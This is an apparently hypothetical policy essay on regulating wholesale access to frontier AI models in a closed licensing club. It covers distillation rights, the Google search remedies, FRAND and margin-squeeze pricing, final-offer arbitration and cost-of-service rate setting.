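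Austria shows how long wholesale entry can take. At the end of 2012, the European Commission allowed two of Austria's four mobile network operators to merge, on condition that the merged company offer up to 30 per cent of its network capacity to as many as 16 virtual operators over ten years. No virtual operator started under this commitment for nearly two years. Austria's telecoms regulator later estimated that smartphone users paid 50 to 90 per cent more in 2013 and 2014 than they would have without the merger, while the competition authority put the general increase at 14 to 20 per cent. Prices fell after virtual operators entered around the start of 2015, but how much the condition contributed is unclear, because one of the most successful entrants, HoT, bought its capacity from a different operator, T-Mobile, which had no duty to sell. A club of AI developers could avoid a similar delay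 by having wholesale contracts in force before it closed.

Access duties may also have reduced investment in mobile networks. Kim and colleagues (2011), in *Access Regulation and Infrastructure Investment in the Mobile Telecommunications Industry*, found that operators in OECD countries invested less where regulators had made access compulsory. As with fixed lines, these countries may also differ in other ways that affect investment.

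A few virtual operators have become network operators. Germany's 1&1 bought spectrum at auction in 2019 for about €1.1 billion and opened its own mobile network in December 2023, which it could do only because the state was selling spectrum. If the club never issued another licence, even the most capable downstream firm would remain a customer.

### The Google search remedy

The most detailed current American order of this kind concerns web search. In August 2024 a federal court found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, largely by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) requires Google to help rivals in three ways:

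- **Index data.** Google must provide a list of the web pages in its index, with each page's address, the dates Google first saw and last visited it, a spam score and a few other labels. Rivals still have to fetch the pages themselves.
- **User data.** Google must share the records of searches and clicks that it uses to build two of its ranking systems. It must do so at least twice, after applying privacy safeguards.
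- **Search results.** For five years a rival may send its users' queries to Google through an API and show Google's ranked results as part of its own service. Google must also supply text advertisements.

Google provides the data at marginal cost, and the search results on terms no worse than its existing customers get. It does not have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or finished language models. On the AI ladder, the order requires something like API use under another brand, plus raw material for building a rival, but not the equivalent of the weights.

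The court also limited how rivals may use Google's search results. In the first year a rival may use them for at most 40 per cent of its American queries, and the cap then falls so that the rival has to develop its own search engine. Only queries from human users in the United States count, which excludes automated collection, and a rival cannot pass on queries from its own resellers. Google may keep its usual restrictions on scraping. According to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*, rivals also may not train large language models on the results, which would be the search equivalent of distillation.

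To qualify, a rival must meet data-security standards, accept regular audits, show a plan to invest and compete, and pose no risk to national security. It must renew its certification every year. A five-member technical committee, which Google pays for, recommends the standards and can inspect Google's source code. Companies that offer generative AI products can also qualify. The Star's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data* (2026) reports that Google objects that this goes too far by helping companies such as OpenAI.

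Certification creates a problem that an AI regulator would also face, because the incumbent would like to read the applicant's business plan. In its *Order* (2026) of 29 May, the US District Court for the District of Columbia rejected automatic access for Google's outside lawyers. Google can ask for the material behind a recommendation only if it believes in good faith that it needs the material to decide whether to object. The court will settle disputes over the plans themselves.

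Nobody can yet tell whether the remedy works. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the judge to suspend the sharing duties, arguing that it could not recover trade secrets once rivals had them. The judge refused in May because sharing was still months away (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). Google may try again once a rival is ready to receive access (Perlman, *Google Denied Early Bid To Pause Search Data Sharing Duties*, 2026). Google challenged the whole verdict in a brief of 22 May (PPC Land, *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*). The government cross-appealed only because the judge had let Google go on paying for default placement, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal* (2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December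 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*), but the appeals court had set no date when the Department filed its brief on 21 October.

Drafters could borrow the security audits, the annual renewal and the technical committee, but they should leave out the falling cap. A search company can respond to such a cap by building its own index, but a downstream firm barred from building a frontier model could only switch to another licensee or shrink.

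The order also raises the question of why a company should share some assets and keep others. In *The Old Natural Monopoly Solution to the New Big Tech Problem*, McNish would make companies share only natural-monopoly assets, judged one at a time. Such an asset has lasting economies of scale or network effects, differs little between suppliers, can be separated from the rest of the business, has kept its position for a long time and serves an important social purpose. A web index might qualify, but a frontier model probably would not, since models differ and developers replace them within months. In a closed club, however, the case for access rests on the legal bar to entry, and McNish's test is more useful for deciding how far access should go. The capacity to run a model is easy to separate from the rest of a licensee's business. But licensees compete to improve the abilities in a model's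 weights, and sharing those abilities would remove much of the reason to improve them.

### The case for a right to distil

The blogger vrypan argues that AI developers should become common carriers, as telephone companies did. A telephone company could charge for calls but could not forbid customers from using its lines to build a competing service. An AI developer could charge what the market would bear, but the customer would own the answers and could use them for any lawful purpose, including training a rival model. Developers trained their models on humanity's accumulated knowledge, so vrypan thinks society should be free to build on the results.

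The argument has some force against a club whose members learned freely from others and then stopped others from learning from them. Distillation can also help ordinary customers. A firm that uses a frontier model for one narrow job can distill it into a small model that does the job far more cheaply, and that option limits what the licensee can charge.

But the telephone analogy fails because enough answers from a model can reproduce much of what the model does, while no number of calls gives a customer a copy of the network. The blogger accepts that token prices would rise, because developers would have to charge distillers for the competition they created. A price cap would prevent licensees from adding that charge.

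### The licensees' objections and Washington's response

Developers' first objection is that distillation lets rivals take the results of expensive research cheaply. Anthropic disclosed in February that about 24,000 fake accounts had exchanged some 16 million messages with Claude, according to *美国加速立法应对'对抗性蒸馏'* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. If the answers averaged 2,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens, the whole collection would have cost $480,000. OpenAI, Google and xAI have also reported distillation in breach of their terms, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*.

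The second objection is about safety. Huxiu explains that a distilled model may pick up the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that American officials fear military use. This is the stronger objection for a club created on safety grounds, but it is also convenient for the developers. Seth (2026), in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, reported that in July Anthropic called for tighter export controls and said Chinese rivals were closing the gap through unauthorised distillation. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation, and computing power clearly matters as well. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, instead of six months,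 if it loses all its overseas computing.

Existing American law is poorly suited to the problem. Huxiu notes that prosecutors struggle to reach people abroad under the computer-fraud statute, and that a trade-secrets claim requires proof linking particular answers to a rival's abilities. On 23 April the White House issued a memorandum on "adversarial distillation". *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank IAPS, criticises it for lacking specific accountability mechanisms. The same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar Supports Trump Administration's Actions to Stop China's AI Theft*), which would use export controls and sanctions against foreign offenders. It was not yet law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged the government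 to pass it. A bipartisan bill announced in October would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write guidance for companies (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the government had not put any Chinese developer on its trade blacklist for distillation. Companies had meanwhile added technical defences. Anthropic, for example, stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract the model's reasoning. Such defences do little against someone who buys records of other people's conversations, a route Martindale (2026) calls elusive in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. China has threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain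 Chinese models.

These measures are aimed mainly at foreign developers and do not settle whether a law-abiding downstream firm in a member country should be allowed to distil frontier models. But a general right to distil would make the measures harder to enforce, because firms could lawfully build large collections of model answers that someone could then copy or sell.

### Whether distillation would reopen the club

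A downstream firm with the right to use a model's answers would still break the rule that closed the club if it distilled those answers into a frontier model. The right would reopen the club only if the rule defined the frontier in a way that left out distilled models.

A definition based on computing power would probably fail, because a distilled model can approach the original's abilities with much less computing. If the law required a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ calculations, a firm could use distillation to come close to the frontier without one. A definition based on tested abilities would cover the distilled model, but the regulator might discover it only after the firm had finished training, since the saved answers used to train it are harder to find than a giant data centre.

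Distilled models would reduce the club's profits even if they stayed below the frontier. Suppose a model costs $4 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month above running costs for six months, until its successor replaces it. Without distilled rivals, the licensee makes a profit of $2 billion. If rivals appear after two months and cut its earnings to $0.2 billion a month, it earns only $2.8 billion over the six months and loses $1.2 billion after development costs. It breaks even if they appear after three and a half months. A right to distil that began six months after release would cost the licensee almost nothing, but it would also do little to lower the price of the newest model.

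A delay protects investment but doesn't improve safety, since a model that can help make a biological weapon is just as dangerous six months later. The licence could instead let customers distil for narrow tasks inside the licensee's own system. OpenAI introduced such a service in 2024, letting customers train its smaller, cheaper models on the answers of its larger ones while keeping the results on its servers. A firm that wanted to take its distilled model elsewhere could submit it for testing, and the regulator would release it only if its abilities were limited enough that anyone would be allowed to publish its weights. A model trained to sort invoices would pass easily. One trained to write software might fail, because the same skill can be used to find and exploit security flaws. This would restrict downstream firms in coding tools, where they compete most directly with the licensees.

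## Agreeing a fair and reasonable price

A duty to sell access does little for a downstream firm if the licensee can charge any price. Many access rules therefore require fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms and leave the parties to agree the price. No court or regulator has yet set a FRAND price for a frontier model. Experience with FRAND pricing comes from patents and, since July 2026, from Google's search data.

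### Patents that nobody can avoid

A technical standard such as 4G or Wi-Fi lets equipment from different makers work together, and a company that follows it has to use every patented invention the standard requires. Suppose one radio technique saves 50 cents a phone compared with the best alternative. Before engineers settle the standard, its inventor can charge at most 50 cents a phone more than the alternative would cost. Once manufacturers have designed their phones around the technique, and switching would cost them $20 a phone, the inventor can charge up to $20 more. The inventor can charge this extra amount because the technique is now part of the standard, even though the invention itself is no better. Standards bodies therefore ask patent owners to promise in advance to license their patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

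The sums in dispute can be far apart. Motorola asked Microsoft for 2.25 per cent of the price of products such as the Xbox. Microsoft estimated that this would come to more than $4 billion a year. In 2013 an American judge set terms worth about $1.8 million a year, after trying to exclude the value that the standards themselves had added.

Judges find it hard to reconstruct what an invention was worth before a standard existed, so they often work from the top down instead. They estimate what all the patents in a standard are worth together and give each owner a share. In the *Innovatio* case of 2013, another American judge took the average price of a Wi-Fi chip, $14.85, and the chipmaker's profit on it, about $1.80. He attributed 84 per cent of that profit to the most important tenth of Wi-Fi patents, about 300 of them. Innovatio owned 19, so its share was

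$1.80 × 0.84 × 19 ÷ 300 ≈ 9.6 cents a chip.

The most common evidence, however, is what other companies have agreed to pay for similar patents.

### Unwired Planet v. Huawei

The best-known case built on such comparable licences is *Unwired Planet International Ltd v Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd & Anor* (Birss, 2017). Unwired Planet had bought a set of phone patents from Ericsson and sued Huawei in London for using them without a licence. Mr Justice Birss started from a 2014 licence between Ericsson and Samsung. According to EPLAW, an association of patent lawyers, he valued Ericsson's own 4G patents at 0.80 per cent of a phone's price and set Unwired Planet's rate at 0.062 per cent. That treats Unwired Planet's patents as worth a little under 8 per cent of Ericsson's. The royalty on a $400 phone is about 25 cents.

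A top-down calculation can check this result. Unwired Planet owned 0.70 per cent of the patents relevant to 4G handsets. If every owner charged the same rate per patent, total royalties would be nearly 9 per cent of the phone's price (0.062 ÷ 0.70). A judge can then ask whether phone makers could plausibly pay that much.

The method is less exact than it looks. According to Kluwer Patent Blog (2017), the judge's reasons for some of his adjustments were unclear. Outsiders can't fully check the adjustments, because the court kept most of the rates in the comparable licences secret (JD Supra, *Final Unwired Planet v Huawei judgment published*). Those rates would have been very useful to the next company to negotiate.

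Contreras (2017), in *Unwired Planet v. Huawei*, highlighted the judge's view that there is only one FRAND rate for any given set of patents and circumstances. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2018, holding that a range of terms could be FRAND, but it left the outcome unchanged. Reddie & Grose's *Unwired Planet v Huawei* reports that the two companies had exchanged offers for more than two years, but the judge found that none of the offers were FRAND.

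Huawei wanted a licence for Britain alone, while Unwired Planet wanted to sell a worldwide one, according to Mishcon de Reya. The judge decided that a worldwide licence was FRAND, and the UK Supreme Court upheld him in 2020. One tribunal can therefore set a price for many countries. If the club spanned several countries, a downstream firm would not have to argue the same case in each of them.

The judge read "non-discriminatory" more narrowly. Small newcomers pay the same benchmark rate as large companies. But Carpmaels & Ransford's *Unwired Planet v Huawei* explains that a company cannot demand a lower rate just because a similar customer received one, unless the difference would distort competition between them. A licence for frontier AI should therefore keep its own non-discrimination duty rather than rely on the "non-discriminatory" part of FRAND.

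### What carries over to model access

Comparable deals are poor evidence of a fair price in a closed club because the licensees set the prices. If three licensees all charge $5 for model use that costs them $2, an arbitrator who looks at recent contracts will conclude that $5 is normal. Prices from before the club closed go out of date within months, but an arbitrator could still use the mark-up from that time. If customers in the open market paid 10 per cent more than the full cost of supply, a licensee that now asks for 150 per cent more should have to explain what has changed. For routine work, an arbitrator could also compare the licensee's price with the price of hosting an open-weight model.

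The top-down method is less suited to AI models. The *Innovatio* judge could divide the profit on a chip by counting patents, because thousands of them contributed to it. A contract-review product usually has one model and one application, and it is worthless if either is missing. The method gives no way to divide the profit between them.

The idea behind FRAND still applies. A licensee may charge for what makes its model good, but not for the fact that governments have forbidden anyone else to build one. Setting the price by value alone would require estimating what customers would pay if the market were still open, and that estimate gets less reliable every year after the market closes. Cost is easier to observe, so the most workable approach is probably to start from the licensee's full cost, including training and a normal return, and check the result against contracts signed while the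 market was open.

### Google's search data

The European Commission recently made a similar choice. Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act obliges Google to share data about what people search for and click on with rival search engines, on FRAND terms. Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, and *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes why almost nobody bought it. Google left out any query that fewer than 30 signed-in users had typed in the previous 13 months, and the data was on average four and a half months old when it arrived. Google also wanted a price based on the data's value.

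On 16 July 2026 the Commission rejected that approach and specified what Google must supply and how it may charge. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the price may cover

incremental cost of sharing + a return on the extra capital that sharing requires.

Incremental cost covers preparing, storing and sending the data, but not running the search engine that produced it. The return may not exceed the weighted average cost of capital of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is the average return Alphabet has to pay its investors and lenders. *Annex C Profitability analysis*, from Britain's competition authority, the CMA, puts that cost at between 10 and 15 per cent and Google's return on general search at more than 40 per cent. If sharing the data tied up €10 million of capital, Google could earn at most €1 million to €1.5 million a year on it, compared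 with over €4 million at the rate it earns on general search.

Google may add a further margin, up to the operating margin of its search business, in exceptional circumstances. These include cases where its own use of the data no longer covers the cost of collecting it, or where the buyer is itself large enough to count as a gatekeeper. Small and medium-sized companies never pay this margin.

The Commission also decided that buyers share the common costs equally. Suppose the system costs €6 million to set up and €2 million a year to run, and four search engines qualify at the start. Each pays €1.5 million once and €500,000 a year. A fifth that joins later also pays €1.5 million, so Google recovers more than it spent on setting up, but the yearly charge falls to €400,000 for everyone. Equal shares are simple but hard on small buyers. With four buyers, a search engine with 50,000 monthly users,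 the minimum to qualify, would pay €10 a year per user towards the running cost, while one with five million users would pay 10 cents. Frontier licensees should probably share common costs according to use instead.

In *Proposed Measures for Google Search Data Sharing under Article 6(11)*, Manne, Auer and Zúñiga (2026) objected to the draft of this formula. They argued that a product with high fixed costs and low marginal costs has no single FRAND price, and that the Commission had left out Google's core investment. The objection is fairly weak for search data, which Google collects anyway and pays for with advertising. It is much stronger for a frontier model, because the developer has to recover training costs by selling access. Drafters who copy the European formula need to add a share of those costs, and how large a share is a question for regulated tariffs.

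The formula has not yet produced a price. Google had to submit its cost estimates by September and must finalise its price offer by January 2027. It appealed to the EU's General Court in late September, warning of "irreversible harm", according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). It also asked the court to suspend the order in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). An appeal does not automatically suspend a Commission decision, so the January deadline stands unless the court suspends the order.

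Some supporters of the order doubt that it will produce a fair price. *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (Rijo, 2026) reports a complaint from DuckDuckGo, a search engine that expects to buy the data, that buyers must pass independent audits every year but no outside auditor checks the costs Google reports. DuckDuckGo has an interest in a lower price, but Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* makes the same criticism. European telephone regulators built their own models of what an efficient network would cost and made companies keep separate accounts for it. But under the search order, the Commission can only reject Google's figures and ask for new ones.

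Wolters Kluwer also points out that a cost-based price changes the seller's incentives. A patent owner wants more licensees and is tempted to overcharge them, but Google can earn almost nothing from selling search data to its competitors, so it is tempted to delay the sale or make the data less useful. A licensee that sells its own applications would face the same temptation, to a degree that depends on the wholesale price.

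### Margin squeeze

Suppose a licensee sells contract review at $10 a task. Its application team spends $5 a task on everything except the model, and the model costs $2, including a share of training and a normal return on capital. The remaining $3 is rent. An equally efficient rival also spends $5, so it can afford at most $5 for the model. Charging the rival $6 would be a margin squeeze, because it would lose $1 on every task and eventually leave the market.

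| Wholesale price | Rival's profit on a task | Licensee's profit if the rival makes the sale | Licensee's profit if it makes the sale itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | −$1 | $4, until the rival leaves | $3 |
| $5 | $0 | $3 | $3 |
| $2 | $3 | $0 | $3 |

A rule against margin squeezes therefore caps the wholesale price at $5, the retail price minus the downstream cost. The cap moves with the retail price, so if the licensee cut that price to $8, it would have to cut the wholesale price to $3.

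The efficient component pricing rule, which the economists Robert Willig and William Baumol developed, gives the same answer by a different method. It sets the wholesale price at the direct cost of access plus the profit the seller gives up by not making the retail sale, which here is $2 + $3 = $5. One advantage is that only efficient firms enter, because a rival that can do the downstream work for $4 makes a profit and one that needs $6 does not. Another is that the licensee has no reason to slow the rival's service, because it earns $3 whoever makes the sale.

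But the rule leaves the whole $3 of rent with the licensee, and users still pay $10. It also protects any further rent the licensees create. If they colluded to raise the retail price to $14, the forgone profit would rise to $7 and the permitted wholesale price to $9. Defenders of the rule answer that some other authority should deal with high retail prices. In 1994 the Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, accepted that answer. It held that New Zealand's dominant telephone company did not break competition law by charging a new rival, Clear Communications, on this basis, even if the charge included monopoly profit. American telephone regulators rejected the rule two years later because it would not bring retail prices down. The American view is better for a club closed by law, where high prices are half the problem.

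The rule can also overstate the licensee's lost profit. If only half of the rival's customers would otherwise have bought from the licensee, the licensee loses $1.50 of profit per task on average, and the rule gives a price of $3.50.

A wholesale price of $2 leaves the licensee no rent on sales to rivals. If several downstream firms can buy at that price, competition should push the retail price towards $7, to users' benefit, but a single rival might charge $9.90 and keep most of the $3. While the retail price stays near $10, the licensee also loses $3 each time a customer moves to a rival, which gives it good reason to degrade the rival's service. A regulator that chooses a cost-based price will therefore depend heavily on the test requests and server records used to enforce the non-discrimination duty.

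A downstream firm's existing legal protection against a margin squeeze depends on where it sues. European courts treat a squeeze by a dominant company as an abuse in its own right, and in *TeliaSonera* (2011) the Court of Justice held that it can be abusive even if the wholesale product is not indispensable. In *linkLine* (2009), however, the US Supreme Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to sell at wholesale commits no violation by squeezing its customers' margins, as long as its retail price is not predatory. The licence itself therefore has to ban margin squeezes to protect American licensees.

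The test is harder to run on real accounts than in the example. A licensee can record the salaries of its application engineers as model research, which lowers its apparent downstream cost and raises the permitted wholesale price. Flat-rate subscriptions also make the retail price per task depend on usage. A customer who pays $200 a month pays $2 per contract if they review 100 contracts and $10 if they review 20. If the average subscriber reviews 40, the retail price is $5 per contract, and after $5 of downstream cost there is nothing left to pay for the model. The regulator should test both the average price across all subscribers and the price to heavy users, because a rival that can win only light users may not survive.

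### Making each side submit a final offer

When the parties cannot agree, someone else has to choose the price. An arbitrator who is free to choose any figure may split the difference, which encourages both sides to exaggerate. The licensee might ask for $9 and the downstream firm might offer $1, each hoping to pull the result in its direction. In final-offer arbitration, which American baseball has used for players' salaries since 1974, each side submits one price and the arbitrator must pick one of the two.

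Suppose both sides expect the arbitrator's estimate of a fair price to be about $3.50, with a standard deviation of 40 cents, and the arbitrator picks whichever offer is closer. If the licensee offers $4.00 and the firm $3.00, each offer has an even chance of being chosen and the expected price is $3.50. If the licensee asks for $4.20, the midpoint between the offers rises to $3.60. The licensee's chance of winning falls to about 40 per cent and the expected price to $3.48, so the higher offer leaves it slightly worse off. For the same reason, the firm does not gain by offering less than $3.00. When the arbitrator's estimate follows a normal distribution, the gap between the two sides' best offers is about 2.5 standard deviations, or $1.00 here.

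The method therefore narrows a dispute only as far as the parties can predict the arbitrator's decision. If the licence required only a "fair and reasonable" price, an arbitrator might justify any price from $2 to $5. If it defined the price as full cost and gave both sides audited accounts, the parties might expect the arbitrator's estimate to be $2, with a standard deviation of 10 cents, and their offers would be about 25 cents apart. The accounts matter because otherwise only the licensee knows its costs. A downstream firm that has to guess them may lose with an offer it would not have made if it had seen the accounts.

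Canada has used this method for wholesale mobile access. In 2021 its telecoms regulator ordered the national operators to let regional companies use their networks, with final-offer arbitration if the two sides could not agree on a price. In July 2023 the regulator chose the rate proposed by the regional company Quebecor over Rogers's. The result was clear, but it came more than two years after the order.

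Final-offer arbitration works best when the dispute is about a single number. If each side's offer also contained rules on monitoring or customer checks, the arbitrator might have to accept weak safety controls to get a reasonable price. The licence should leave those rules to the safety regulator and let the arbitrator decide only the price.

### Delay by either side

Either party may gain by stalling. A licensee that has not yet begun to supply a rival keeps the retail customers to itself while the talks continue. A downstream firm that already has access at too low a price benefits more the longer the talks last. Patent lawyers call the first tactic hold-up and the second hold-out. Unwired Planet sued in 2014 and did not get a price until 2017. A frontier developer that replaces its main model twice a year would have released about six models in that time.

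A deadline for settling the price helps, but continued supply during the dispute matters more. When News Corporation took control of the satellite broadcaster DirecTV, American regulators let rival distributors take certain price disputes to final-offer arbitration and keep carrying News Corporation's channels in the meantime. In 2024 the English Court of Appeal held that a willing patent owner in Panasonic's position would grant the phone maker Xiaomi an interim licence until the court had set the final terms. Wolters Kluwer criticises the European search-data order for having no such arrangement, since Google need not supply anyone until there is a price.

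A frontier licence could require supply to begin within days at a provisional price, which would be corrected with interest once the arbitrator has decided. Suppose a firm buys a million tasks a month at a provisional $3, and after three months the arbitrator chooses $2. The licensee refunds $3 million plus interest. If the provisional price had been $6, the firm would have lost $1 million a month and might have closed before the refund arrived, so the provisional price must pass the margin-squeeze test too. A firm with weak finances could run up a bill at a low provisional price and then go bankrupt. The licensee should be able to ask it for a deposit, but not one so large that it amounts to a refusal to supply.

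Arbitration also costs money, which favours the licensee. A firm that spends $1 million a year on model access will not pay lawyers $500,000 to cut its bill by a fifth. The licence should let small customers bring a joint case and entitle them to any price already won by a customer in a similar position.

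## Setting prices by regulation

A regulator can set prices in advance for every customer, including firms too small to bring an arbitration case, whereas arbitration settles one price at a time, after a dispute has begun. No government sets prices this way for frontier models, so the licensees in this section are hypothetical, and the evidence comes mainly from electricity, telephones, airlines and cable television.

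### Dividing costs by tokens

American electricity regulators usually set prices by cost of service. They first work out how much revenue the utility needs in a year:

required revenue = operating cost + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over its useful life. The rate base is the invested capital on which the company may earn a return, and it shrinks as depreciation pays that capital back. Regulators then divide required revenue by expected sales to get a price, a method that American Affairs' *How Will Data Centers Pay for Power?* calls "one big division problem".

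Suppose a licensee spends $18 billion a year running its model and serving customers, and has spent $24 billion on training. The regulator allows a 12 per cent return and expects customers to use 10 quadrillion tokens a year.

| | Two-year model life | One-year model life |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | $18.00bn | $18.00bn |
| Depreciation | $12.00bn | $24.00bn |
| Return (12% of $24bn) | $2.88bn | $2.88bn |
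| Required revenue | $32.88bn | $44.88bn |
| Price per million tokens | $3.29 | $4.49 |

Here a change of one year in the model's life moves the price by $1.20, while a change of one percentage point in the allowed return moves it by only 2.4 cents. Electricity companies and their customers often fight hardest over the allowed return.

A wrong sales forecast can do even more damage. OpenAI's annual revenue rate tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to over $40 billion, according to You and Bye (2026) in *An update on AI's most important number*. If the invented licensee's sales and operating cost also tripled, a price of about $2.30 would cover everything. At the old price of $3.29, it would collect nearly $30 billion too much in a year. Costs can rise just as fast. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's computing bill at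 $433 million in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

An American rate case often takes most of a year, and by then a licensee's cost and sales figures would be out of date. The regulator could correct the price every quarter and order refunds, but a licensee would have little reason to cut costs if it had to refund everything it saved.

### How long a model lasts

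Even one year may overstate a model's commercial life. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for about four months in 2025. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's products earned about $2 billion in gross profit over those months, and that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the launch. If the invented licensee had to recover its $24 billion in four months, it would need to charge $9.29 per million tokens.

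Assuming a longer life for each model mostly delays when customers pay for it. Suppose the licensee trains a new $24 billion model every year. With a two-year life, the price is $3.29 in the first year. From the second year, customers pay half the cost of each of two models, plus a return on both, and the price rises to $4.63. That is more than the steady $4.49 under a one-year life, because investors wait longer to get their money back.

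The greater danger is that a rival's release makes the model worthless after one year, with $12 billion still in the rate base. Electricity regulators call this a stranded cost. Either later customers pay for a model they do not use, or investors take a loss and demand a higher return next time. A regulator could avoid much of the problem by setting depreciation in proportion to use. Models less than six months old earn most of Anthropic's revenue, so if this model followed the same pattern, most of its training cost would be charged in the first six months. This would raise the price of the newest model, but the customers using it would be the ones paying.

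### Who pays for failed training runs

Utilities can normally recover costs they incurred prudently, even if an investment turns out badly. Some American states also require that an asset be "used and useful" before customers pay for it. Pennsylvania applied that rule to nuclear plants that its utilities had planned and cancelled, and the Supreme Court upheld the result in *Duquesne Light v. Barasch* (1989).

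Suppose the licensee spent another $6 billion on training runs that produced nothing it could sell. If customers pay for those runs too, the price under a two-year life rises from $3.29 to $3.66. If investors pay, they will want a higher return on the successful runs, so customers may end up paying anyway. The regulator could instead give every licensee the same allowance for failed runs, based on past experience, and let those that spend less on failures keep the difference. With only three or four licensees, though, one company's bad year would shift the average.

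The regulator would also have to decide what counts as a failure. OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, and Sevilla and colleagues found no clear way to assign a share of it to GPT-5. Some of the work that led to GPT-5 went into earlier models, and an experiment that fails can still teach researchers what to avoid.

A licensee that scraps a model because it is dangerous should recover its full investment, whatever the general rule for failed projects. If scrapping the model meant losing the whole investment, the licensee would have a strong financial reason to release it.

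### Splitting costs with the licensee's own use

Developers use much of their computing power for work other than serving customers. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

Suppose the invented licensee's own researchers use as many tokens as its customers do, and the $18 billion of operating cost covers only the customers' share. If half of the training cost is assigned to the researchers' use, customers pay $2.54 per million tokens instead of $3.29. But if the researchers were building the next model, the $7.44 billion assigned to their use is part of that model's cost, and next year's customers will pay it. The regulator has to make sure that the licensee doesn't charge customers twice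 for the same cost.

A price regulator needs to know who used the computing power and for what. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how developers allocate computing power so the public can follow AI progress. The same figures would help the regulator, but it would need them audited and broken down by product.

The regulator should assign the cost of serving free users to the licensee's consumer business. Sevilla and colleagues infer from press reports that OpenAI spent around $4 billion on free users in 2025, almost as much as on paying ones. A developer may reasonably treat this spending as advertising for its chatbot, but a downstream firm that sells a competing chatbot should not have to pay for it through the price of API access.

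### Pricing models of unequal quality

A single price per token would make little sense, because most licensees sell more than one model and models differ in quality. In spring 2026 Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens (the tokens a model writes) for Opus 4.7. DeepSeek charged $0.87 for V4-Pro during a sale and planned to return to $3.48, according to readers' comments on *AI companies are already profitable in the way that matters*.

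Regulators can measure the cost of running each model, but the cost of training may apply to several models. Suppose the licensee's large model costs $5 per million tokens to run, and a small model derived from it costs $1. If customers use 2 quadrillion tokens of the large model and 8 quadrillion of the small one, running both accounts for the $18 billion of operating cost. Spreading the remaining $14.88 billion equally across all tokens gives prices of $6.49 and $2.49 per million.

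If a good open-weight substitute for the small model sells at $1.50, the small model's customers will leave. The large model's customers then have to cover all the training costs and pay $12.44. If the licensee instead sold the small model at $1.40, each sale would contribute 40 cents to training costs and the large model's price would be $10.84. Economists call this Ramsey pricing, after Frank Ramsey's 1927 work on taxation. Customers who can easily leave contribute less to shared costs, and everyone else pays less than if those customers had left.

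The regulator could therefore limit the average price across a licensee's models and let the licensee set the relative prices. But the licensee might then charge most for whichever service its downstream rivals need. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a provider that charges competing firms separately for fine-tuning and for running the tuned model, and sets both prices to maximise its total profit. If a regulator capped only the price of running the model, such a provider could raise the price of fine-tuning. The limit should cover both services, and the ban on margin squeezes should apply to each model separately.

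### The reward for buying more computing power

Cost-of-service regulation can also change what the licensee buys. In *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint* (1962), the economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson showed that a company will use too much capital if its regulator lets it earn more on capital than the capital costs. If r is the true cost of capital and s is the higher return the regulator allows, the company behaves as though capital cost only

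r − λ(s − r) ÷ (1 − λ),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how tightly the limit binds. With a true cost of 10 per cent, an allowed return of 12 per cent and λ of one half, the company invests as if capital cost 8 per cent.

Suppose the licensee could spend $3 billion more on engineering and train an equally good model with $20 billion of computing instead of $24 billion, saving $1 billion overall. The engineers' pay is an operating cost, which earns no return, while every dollar of computing in the rate base earns two cents a year more than it costs to finance. The licensee therefore makes $480 million a year above its cost of capital on the larger run and $400 million on the smaller one, so it chooses the larger.

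The same incentive favours owning data centres over renting them, because a regulated developer can pass rent on to customers but earns no profit on it. Anthropic already plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini 2026). Cost-of-service regulation would add to its commercial reasons for doing so.

This bias wastes electricity customers' money. In frontier AI, it would also reward larger training runs, even though slowing their growth may be one reason for closing the club. A price regulator should therefore not add a training run to the rate base unless the safety authority has approved its size.

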